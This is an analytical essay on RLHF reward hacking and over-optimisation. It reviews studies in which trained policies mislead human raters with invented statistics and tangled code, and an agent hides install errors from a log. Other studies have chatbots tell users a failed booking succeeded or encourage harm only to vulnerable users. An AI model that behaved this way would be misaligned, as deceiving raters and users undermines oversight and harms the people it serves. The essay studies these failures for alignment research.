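Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this point in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They searched for bad answers that three leading reward models overrated, first by running ordinary reinforcement learning against the reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results, and then by training a policy specifically to find the reward model's errors. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored one answer higher and human judges preferred the other. Ordinary over-optimisation succeeded 18% to 24% of the time, and the specialised attack 79% to 100%. The reward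 models therefore had many gross errors that ordinary training had not reached, as the sceptic's argument requires. Still, an error rate of about a fifth is not small, and the human judges looked at only about 50 pairs for each method.

The sceptic also expected sample efficiency to keep improving, and it has. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of collecting feedback for a language model with 9 billion parameters. The baseline was offline RLHF, which collects every comparison from the starting model before training the policy. The best method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. To choose which answers to compare, it used the policy to generate 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which of any two answers a rater would prefer. It then collected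 a label for the pair on which those predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons collected this way would be as useful as a billion offline ones, although the projection extends two fitted curves far beyond the data. They also found that frequent updates are not enough, since earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In those methods, the signal that reinforces an answer was the predicted probability that it would beat the other answer, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal kept training stable.

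In these experiments, a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback replaced the human raters and also scored the final policies. The experiments therefore did not test how human rater error would affect the tenfold gain. The simulated rater also answered immediately, whereas a policy that updates after every 64 comparisons would often have to wait for real raters.

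### Whether fixing one exploit fixes others

Gleave accepted that enough rounds of feedback would probably produce an accurate reward model. He was unsure how many rounds that would take, which depends on how well a correction generalises.

If a hypothetical reward model has 1,000 kinds of exploit and each round of labelling removes one kind, getting down to 10 takes 990 rounds. If each round removes a tenth of the kinds that are left, it takes about 44, because $1000 \times 0.9^{44}$ is just under 10. At 1,000 comparisons a round, the first case requires 990,000 comparisons and the second about 44,000. Refitting may also introduce new errors. If each round removes a tenth of the exploits but adds five new ones, the number settles at 50, where each round adds as many as it removes. If each round removes one and adds one, the number stays at 1,000.

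In the slow case, Gleave argued, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy's outputs directly. He thought this case was a real possibility because attackers still succeed against models that have had adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that fool a model and then train the model on them. This training makes models harder to fool, but FAR AI pointed to language models that attackers could exploit even after extensive adversarial training. RLHF with online feedback is a kind of accidental adversarial training, and Gleave saw no reason why it should work better than the deliberate kind.

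Bukharin and colleagues tried the deliberate kind on reward models. Their attacking policy earned a high reward for answers that the target reward model scored well and a second reward model scored badly:

$$R_{\text{attack}}(x,y) = R_{\text{target}}(x,y) - \lambda R_{\text{second}}(x,y)$$

This applied only to answers that the target scored above the starting model's average, and $\lambda$ set how much the second model's low score counted. The attack found a different weakness in each of the three leading models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. An attack on one model rarely worked on another, so developers who learn of a flaw in someone else's reward model may learn nothing about their own.

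In a separate experiment, they added about 1,000 attacking answers to a reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the improved reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps. The whole procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF but no extra human labels.

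This is a better result than Gleave's comparison would suggest, since a correction that covered only the exact answers in the data would not have stopped the attack. The fix clearly generalised within one family of exploits, but the test used the same kind of attack that had supplied the training examples, so it is unclear how far the fix would extend to other families. That kind of attack can only find errors on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any flaw they share. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, probably because the examples were too similar to one another.

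### What repeated rounds achieve

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of feedback and training four times, using a policy with 410 million parameters and main reward models with 70 million. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, a larger "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. In each round, it compared the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, the developers' reward model trained on those comparisons, and then the policy trained against that reward model.

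The loop helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that distance, as long as the policy had restarted from the imitation model each time. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the newest ones, or a sample of constant size, took less computing but worked less well. Averaging the scores of the reward models from different rounds did not close this gap, although it came closer with larger reward models.

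Most of the gains had come by the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every method tested. This fits the view in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that some exploitation is unavoidable, because a reward model compresses complicated human values into a much simpler measure. But four rounds with small models cannot show whether the remaining over-optimisation would eventually disappear. The sceptic's argument can hold even if it never does, as long as it stays small enough for the policy to keep improving.

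### Rolling the policy back

The results depended heavily on where the policy started each round. When each round continued from the last one's final policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was learning from new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which leaves training fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies worked better, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

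New labels can correct the reward model without repairing a policy already trained on the earlier version. This weakens the claim that reward-model errors only raise the number of labels needed.

Gleave had suggested a remedy in the 2023 exchange. Developers would train the policy against the current reward model, collect human judgements of the results, and refit the reward model. Then they would return the policy to its last checkpoint, a copy saved before that round of training, and repeat the round with the new reward model. They could do this once per checkpoint or keep going until people approved of the results. Because the developers would discard the copy that behaved badly, the surviving policy would never have received a reward for an exploit that the raters caught.

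The most obvious drawback of rolling back or restarting is the extra compute. Suppose a training run has ten equal stretches. Rolling back once after each stretch means training twenty stretches and throwing away ten. Restarting from the beginning after every refit, and training one stretch further each time, takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ stretches. Asghari and colleagues note that policies improve as developers refit more often, but that training new models from scratch each time takes too much compute, so their method makes small updates instead. Wolf and colleagues point out that restarting also limits how far a policy can get, because in each round it has to regain what it achieved in the last.

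Gleave also expected rollback to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF. He proposed measuring the difference as a "robustness tax", an estimate of the extra labels developers need because a policy can exploit their reward models. The sceptic wondered how the extra labels would improve safety, since only sample efficiency seemed to be at stake. Gleave thought they would protect against a policy that learns to hide a rewarded habit when developers later penalise it. Wolf and colleagues measured only answer quality, so their results don't show whether this happens. The results do give developers a reason to restart from an earlier policy even if every exploit is benign, because restarting produced better answers.

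### Whether dropping the reward model helps

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* showed that over-optimisation persists under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the sceptic had hoped would remove the problem because it has no separate reward model. The mathematics of DPO helps to explain why the problem persists.

Rearranging the formula for the ideal RLHF policy gives the reward as

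$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. DPO substitutes this expression into the reward model's loss and adjusts the policy directly. Every policy therefore has an implicit reward model, and fitting the policy to the comparisons fits both at once.

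The comparisons give no information about answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting model gives A and B equally often. In the only two comparisons, one rater preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. DPO's loss is then smallest when the policy also gives A and B equally often. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that gives each of them 5% of the time and C, which no rater has seen, the other 90%. The loss is the same for both policies, even if C is gibberish. In small artificial tasks, DPO and two related methods did shift probability towards such unseen answers.

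The main experiments trained policies with between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. When the KL penalty was weak, the summaries were usually best after only a quarter of the data and got worse with further training. With DPO, the implicit reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries, so developers could not have used it to decide when to stop training. Results from a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), give the sceptic some support. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred answer and the other one, and it showed little or no over-optimisation at the largest model size.

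These tests used a fixed set of comparisons. Online versions of DPO generate new answers during training, so raters could see answer C and reject it. That may well fix the problem, but the fix would come from the new feedback, not from removing the separate reward model. Removing the reward model can also hurt performance. Asghari and colleagues tried to update a policy online without one, and their best attempt beat offline RLHF but fell well short of their online method with a reward model.

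### When exploitation outruns labelling

Even an exploit that every rater would reject can spread before the labels arrive. Suppose an exploit appears in 1 answer in 10,000, and training doubles its odds every 100 updates. Raters who look at 1,000 answers will probably miss it at first. After 700 updates it appears in about 1.3% of answers, so a sample of 1,000 contains about 13 examples. If the developers then label the sample and refit the reward model in 100 updates, the exploit will have reached about 2.5% of answers, compared with 45% if they take 600 updates.

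FAR AI worried that exploits could outpace new feedback, and Gleave expected that they would. He observed that online feedback is a nuisance to collect and that developers seem to collect as little as they can. The sceptic replied that developers already collect it to avoid such exploits. They can also pause the policy's training until the labels are ready. As long as the outputs stay within the training run, pausing makes the exploit a problem of time and money rather than safety.

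The two also disagreed about whether the demand for labels would grow. Gleave expected it to grow once RLHF had to teach superhuman abilities instead of selecting abilities the starting model already has. The sceptic replied that a model may already need to be smarter than the people who wrote its training text to predict that text well, so RLHF might only have to bring out existing abilities. The experiments on repeated feedback don't resolve this disagreement because none of them tested a policy that was better than people at its task.

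Developers have looked for substitutes for human labels because of their cost. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes good preference data as expensive and slow to collect. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces one substitute back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model compares answers according to written principles. A 2023 comparison found that AI feedback gave results about as good as human feedback. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning* itself computes a reward from the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text, without using human labels or asking a model to judge the answers. Coded tests that check whether a program runs correctly also replace human raters.

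Training of this kind can use fresh outputs throughout without a person there to notice when something is wrong. It is unclear how much of the training of today's leading models relies on AI judges and coded tests, or what share of outputs people check. The sceptic took the commercial popularity of RLHF as a sign that human labels were cheap enough, but a large move to automated graders would suggest that they were not, at least for some tasks.

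An AI judge can still catch exploits, but not reliably. Bukharin and colleagues had two language models judge the same kinds of attack as their human judges. For the reward model that overrated gibberish in long answers, people judged the attack successful 83% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 71%, and Llama 405B only 24%. Part of the gap may be due to a stricter rule for the AI judges, whose preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. On another reward model, which overrated answers with missing punctuation, both AI judges came within a few points of the human figure, so a developer who relied on Llama 405B would have caught most of those exploits but missed most of the gibberish.

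### What more labels cannot fix

A reward model can be right on average and still make rare, serious errors. If an exploit appears in 1 answer in 100,000 and raters check 20,000 answers, the chance that they see it at least once is about 18%. Missing it hardly matters if the exploit only garbles a summary, but if it deletes a company's files, new labels can't restore them.

The sceptic said this too, and had assumed throughout that no single output could do great harm. For cases where one could, the sceptic thought a reward model might still provide safety by screening outputs before they took effect. To do so, it could never give a very bad output a decent score, which is a much harder standard than being right on average. The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked were far from meeting it. The standard would be even harder to meet with a system that could plan an irreversible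 action and carry it out on the first attempt.

The loop also fails if raters approve of the exploit, as they did with the wrong answer about the lease. The sceptic accepted this limit too. In the sceptic's view, RLHF can work with reward models that a policy could easily fool, but only if the raters are hard to fool.

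## How training can teach a model to fool its raters

Raters can be easy to fool because many of them work quickly and check only part of what they read. A policy trained on their judgements gets no extra reward for avoiding an error they never notice, and may get much more reward by making that error more often.

### From an overlooked error to a fooled rater

Suppose a publisher trains a model to summarise medical trials. Raters have four minutes to check each summary against a twelve-page paper. They approve the summary if all its numbers appear in the paper, but they rarely check whether a number describes all the patients or only a subgroup in whom the drug happened to work well.

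Some summaries that present a subgroup's result as the main finding therefore win approval, and they may even beat accurate summaries because they sound more interesting. The reward model learns to predict this approval and gives such summaries high scores, so training makes them more common. Raters look up the numbers in the new summaries as before and approve them. Doctors who read the published summaries may well look up the numbers and accept them too.

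A small bias is enough to start this process. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the tendency of language models to agree with a belief that the user has expressed, even a false one. They show that the direction of change depends on whether the starting model's agreeing answers score higher, on average, than its other answers. For the ideal RLHF policy, the early change in the share of agreeing answers is

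$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share in the starting model and the bars mark average scores. If 20% of answers agree and they lead by 0.3 points, training with $\beta$ at 0.5 raises the share to about 30%. The same algebra works for any other trait, such as leading with a subgroup. Random mistakes by raters tend to cancel out in the averages, but a blind spot that most raters share does not.

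Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common, and it otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. Developers can often penalize agreement this way because the user's belief is in the prompt. To penalize the misleading summaries, they would need someone who had read the trials.

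### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens to real people. Their first task used questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the policy had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the general one from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.

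The second task was writing Python programs for problems that came with an average of 34 tests each. Another 7-billion-parameter model, from DeepSeek, wrote the programs. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the DeepSeek model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the two-test reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

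Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The results covered 250 questions per task.

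| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column, the false positive rate, covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong outputs were. Evaluators did worse than chance when judging outputs from the policy trained with the task-specific reward model.

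The evaluators had not reduced their effort. The readers used their full three minutes either way, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Even so, 71% and 76% of the readers got worse under the two reward models, as did 90% of the students. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

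The evaluators' comments show how the outputs misled them. On a question about academic publishing, the trained model invented economic statistics and presented them as quotations, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model also invented evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. It had also sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, which exposed its errors, but after training it argued consistently for the wrong answer.

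The trained policy's wrong programs were more tangled, so evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The trained policy also made fewer of the obvious mistakes evaluators looked for first.

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models on the true reward and showed people the outputs for 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On the reading task, training had not rewarded good arguments, so evaluators often found the models' arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". How misleading the models became therefore depended on what reinforcement learning rewarded.

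The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators were in a hurry. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, and they asked only whether an output was correct. The programming result shows that a policy trained to pass two simple tests can fool people who use similar tests, but it does not involve a learned reward model.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem in the code when they tried to build on the study. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that neither reward model received the passages. Each had only a question, two answers and an argument, so it could not check the argument against the text. The policy received only the opening of each passage, because the code cut off the rest. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough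 to settle the question, it judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions.

Under these conditions the policy usually had to guess, and the reward model could not penalise a wrong guess. Training could still make the arguments more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues trained policies with the original code, the policies learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

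They first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model: the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the policy and the reward model the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy give its argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (their training curves show 36% to 70%). When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose.

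Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design. They argued that real raters have no time to check a long source, so a reward model that never sees the source is a fair stand-in for them, and that many companies also cut off long inputs. They had not prompted the policy to deceive or rewarded it for doing so. A version of the critique also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. One commenter there found the reply unconvincing because the original paper had presented its training as standard and contrasted it with studies that used rewards designed to fail.

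The critics are right to object to the word "standard", because a company that wanted a policy to answer questions about documents would normally give it the documents. The control run does not support the claim either. Rewarding the correct answer removes both the raters' weaknesses and the reward model's lack of access to the passage, so the run cannot separate their effects.

But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that people would catch the corrected policy's remaining errors. In the run with shortened passages, they counted reward hacking as absent because accuracy did not fall. Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that approval rises without a rise in accuracy, and nobody showed the new arguments to people. Chandna and colleagues also ran no new training on the programming task. They found that the original code cut off about a third of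 the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The reading experiment is therefore good evidence that RLHF can teach a policy to argue convincingly for guesses when the reward model can't check them, but poor evidence of how often this happens when the policy has the information it needs and can get more reward by being right. The programming result has held up better, though it is based on ten evaluators.

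### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters often lack information that the policy has, even when the code has no mistakes. For example, an AI agent may run hundreds of commands but show the rater only a short log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out what RLHF rewards in such cases.

Let $s$ be everything that happened and $G(s)$ its true value. The rater sees only an observation $o(s)$, and has a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about how likely each possible course of events $s'$ is, given that observation. With enough comparisons, RLHF learns the value that the rater would expect:

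$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

The rater's overestimate is $E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big)$. Lang and colleagues say a policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it looks better to raters (its average $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher) and raters overestimate it by more (its average $E^+$ is higher).

In their main example, an agent has installed graphics drivers and may now install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. If the attempt fails, the log normally shows an error, but the agent can add a command that discards error messages. Leaving CUDA alone is worth 0, a failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −5 − $r$, where $r$ is an extra penalty for hiding it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a probability $p$ that the agent hid a failure, and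 otherwise assumes that it never tried. So a silent log looks worth $-p(5+r)$, and hiding a failure earns a higher reward than showing it whenever

$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

When $r = 1$ and the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure, the rater values the log at −3, which beats the −5 for an honest error message. A hidden failure is actually worth −6, so the rater overestimates each one by 3 points. If half of all attempts fail, the average overestimate is 1.5, and Lang and colleagues found the same figure when they simulated this case. The agent stops hiding errors only when the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83%.

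Making the rater more suspicious can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA would almost certainly fail to install, so the agent should not try. A very suspicious rater takes a log with no CUDA output as a sign of concealment, and RLHF then teaches the agent to make the pointless attempt just so the log shows an error. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, giving up true value to stop the rater from underestimating the policy. They prove that if the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the rater, then the policy RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

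The theorem is about ideal training, so it describes real systems better as training improves. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, because that method learns from the same comparisons. The gap would close if raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic.

Developers could instead build the rater's limited view into the training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The method found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. In the fourth, with the half-suspicious rater, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards errors, so the rater's choices could not reveal how much they would value a success with errors shown over one with errors discarded. The method also required exact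 knowledge of the rater's beliefs. These results all come from toy problems with a simulated rater, so they show that an incentive to fool raters exists, but not how often real training produces models that act on it.

### Selection and intention

The agent in the CUDA example need not want the rater to believe something false. During training, it tries both commands, and the one that leads to higher scores becomes more common. Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive because they follow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. An agent can fit this definition without representing what the rater believes, much as a harmless insect can look like a wasp without knowing what birds avoid.

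A policy might instead represent that its answer is wrong and choose words that hide this, as in the warfarin case. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they found "unintended", but they mean unintended by the developers. If the critics are right about the missing text, the policy could hardly have known that its answers to most of the reading questions were wrong, so its behaviour there looks more like bluffing than lying.

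Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the policy's internal activations. They used a detector similar to one that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the policy from ordinary training, it did little better than chance. The policy may have had no internal record that its programs were wrong, or the record may have taken a form that the detector could not read.

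Models can deliberately conceal what they are doing. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it is doing so. Its developers trained it to behave this way so that others could test methods of finding hidden objectives, so it is not evidence of whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a model. Lang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information, but this does not show that o1 learned to do so because of raters' blind spots.

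### Practising on the reward model

In the 2023 exchange, the sceptic mentioned that a policy might learn to lie by first practising on the reward model, which would connect the crude exploits of earlier experiments to rater deception. This was one of several ways the sceptic listed in which a weak reward model might do more than waste labels. Gleave said that side effects of this general kind were his central concern.

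A policy may learn to fool human raters by first learning to fool a reward model, which is easier. Suppose the reward model gives extra credit for quotations but cannot check them. The policy earns high scores by inventing clumsy quotations that any rater would catch. Raters catch them, and the developers refit the reward model. By then, the policy has had thousands of graded attempts at inventing evidence. It may move on to plausible quotations much sooner than a policy that had never invented any, because training can only reinforce behaviour that the policy already tries occasionally.

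Wen and colleagues' programming results fit the first part of this account. The trained model's wrong programs passed three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves and that weren't used in training, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. What the model learned from an automatic grader therefore also worked on people. This may be simply because the grader and the people had the same weakness, rather than because the model had learned a general skill at deception.

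These experiments don't test the second part, in which the habit survives correction. A direct test would train one copy of a model against a flawed reward model and then a corrected one, and train a second copy against only the corrected one. If people later approved more of the first copy's wrong answers, the early training would have done lasting damage. The sceptic would be right that the only harm was the need for extra labels if people approved wrong answers from both copies equally often.

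### Newer and larger models

Later studies disagree about how much preference training contributes to dishonesty, partly because they measure different things. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often models use language that shows little regard for truth. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the highest satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. Misleading language also became more common on a test about products for sale. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. Approval and misleading language rose together, but a vague answer does not necessarily make anyone believe something false.

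*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared versions of larger models (8 to 70 billion parameters) that had learned only by imitation with versions that had also had preference training. It measured how often they faked compliance with a harmful request by giving an answer that was subtly wrong. The versions with preference training did this slightly less often, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that preference training makes models more dishonest in general. But the paper compared only six versions, and faking an answer to a harmful request is different from hiding an error that a rater would have penalised.

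Neither study repeated Wen and colleagues' comparison of people's verdicts with known correct answers. A larger model will make fewer errors on a given task, which leaves fewer for raters to miss. But it may also defend its remaining errors more persuasively, and developers will give it harder tasks. It is unclear whether raters will miss more errors or fewer overall.

Raters may also get better help. Wen and colleagues tested unaided people, and disabled copying on the programming page so that evaluators could not paste the code into ChatGPT. An AI assistant could write harder tests, criticise an argument or argue for the opposite answer. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in earlier research with the same kind of passages had a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. Such a tool would have exposed the invented statistics about publishing, but not the selective use of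 real quotations to support a wrong answer, which Wen and colleagues also saw. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on subtly misleading errors.

### Where the correction loop breaks

Online feedback fails when a model deceives its raters, because it depends on them recognising bad outputs. Even if the raters see hundreds of examples and the reward model learns their verdicts perfectly, it learns to reward the bad outputs because the raters approved them.

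Wen and colleagues' false positive rates suggest that evaluators would reject about 704 of every 1,000 wrong programs before training and 521 after it. The reward model would therefore receive fewer corrections in the next round of labels, just as the errors became harder to spot. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes that reward models and policies adapt to each other in this way and often settle on shared blind spots, although this is a hypothesis rather than a measured result.

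Gleave's rollback scheme fails for the same reason, since developers would return to an earlier checkpoint only if people objected to the new one. Commercial pressure doesn't help much either. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can also be misled into thinking a model has improved. Seeing approval rise, they might reasonably conclude that customers will be pleased.

Better-informed labels could still expose the errors. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap judgements based on partial information with expensive ones based on full information. As a rough illustration, if developers in the CUDA example fully inspected a share of the installations and averaged the scores, a hidden failure would earn −3 if uninspected and −6 if inspected. They would have to inspect more than two-thirds of the installations before hiding an error scored worse on average than admitting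 it. If they inspected only one in twenty, they would need to score each concealment they found below −43.

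## How training on user approval can harm the users

Users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down before they have experienced its consequences, so they may approve a misleading answer that later harms them. Their ratings are still an attractive source of online feedback because they are free, unlike full inspections and better-informed raters, and because they apply to answers from the newest version of the policy.

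### Approval now, harm later

Suppose a nurse, angry after a bad shift, shows a chatbot the resignation email she just wrote. The chatbot could praise her courage and tell her to send it, or suggest that she sleep on it. She would rate the first answer higher. If she sends the email and then spends four months looking for work, she may change her mind about the advice, but the developers will already have trained on her thumbs-up.

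Let $a$ be the praising answer's lead in immediate approval, and $h$ the extra harm it does later, measured on the same scale. Its true lead is $a-h$, but the user's rating reflects only $a$. Suppose $a$ is 1.5, $h$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Ideal training on the true reward would divide the odds of the praising answer by 148, whereas training on her rating would multiply them by 20. More ratings from people in her position would give a more precise estimate of $a$ but no information about $h$.

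Paid raters might also like praise, but as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out, a policy normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it. It can therefore exploit only the weaknesses that many raters share. When users give the feedback, the policy can fit its answer to what a user has told it about her job, her worries and what she hopes to hear.

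Customers enjoy flattery, at least for a while, so the commercial pressure that the sceptic expected to remove exploits may give a developer who follows customer satisfaction a reason to keep this one.

### Experiments with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training on such ratings, using language models to play the users. Their main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, the policy talked to simulated users, who rated its answers. The researchers then trained it to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and doesn't need comparisons between answers. They started the next round with the newly trained policy.

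They built four kinds of conversation, and the policy learned a harmful way to please users in each:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drinking heavily or stealing, and gave high ratings for support. The policy learned to encourage them and sometimes told them how to go about it.
- In booking conversations, a ticketing tool failed where users could not see it. The policy learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it had not tried, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
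- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The policy learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, the policy learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model had almost never behaved badly outside the advice conversations. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

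The researchers wrote simulated users who rewarded harmful answers, and they concede that their advice conversations were unrealistic. The results show how quickly training exploits such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Most people who ask a therapist for help with their drinking would probably dislike being told to have another drink.

### Singling out a few users

A policy could still do harm even if only a few users gave such ratings. Suppose that 2% of users are easily manipulated, and that encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 2.

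| Policy | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 2 = −1.90 |
| Encourages nobody | 0 |
| Encourages only the easily manipulated | 0.02 × 3 = +0.06 |

Encouraging everyone would be a bad strategy, so training should remove it. Encouraging only the vulnerable users earns the most reward. Its advantage is tiny when averaged over all conversations, but it is the full 3 points in a conversation with one of those users, which gives training a clear signal.

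Williams and colleagues ran this test on the therapy conversations. The policy received notes hinting that each user either was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made independent decisions. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while behaving properly with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group became smaller. The notes also did not need to describe anyone as gullible, because the policy could learn to use other differences between the groups.

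*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* groups sycophancy with padding, as an exploit of surface features that raters happen to like. That description fits a policy that flatters everyone, but a policy can also learn which users to flatter. This more specific behavior is much harder to catch, because average satisfaction barely changes and someone who tries the chatbot with ordinary questions will get sensible answers.

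Public benchmarks also did not detect the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues tested their trained policies on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often did not change even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% had, the policy's scores matched the starting model's. To find the behavior, an outside tester would have had to guess which kind of user to imitate. The developers had a better chance because they could read the conversations they had trained on.

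### What safety data and filters did

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed public safety datasets, in which people had marked which answers were harmless, into every round of training. This did little to stop the therapy policy from encouraging harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the policy's benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the remedy was working.

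Before training, they also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful. For judging harm, they tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale. In one version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

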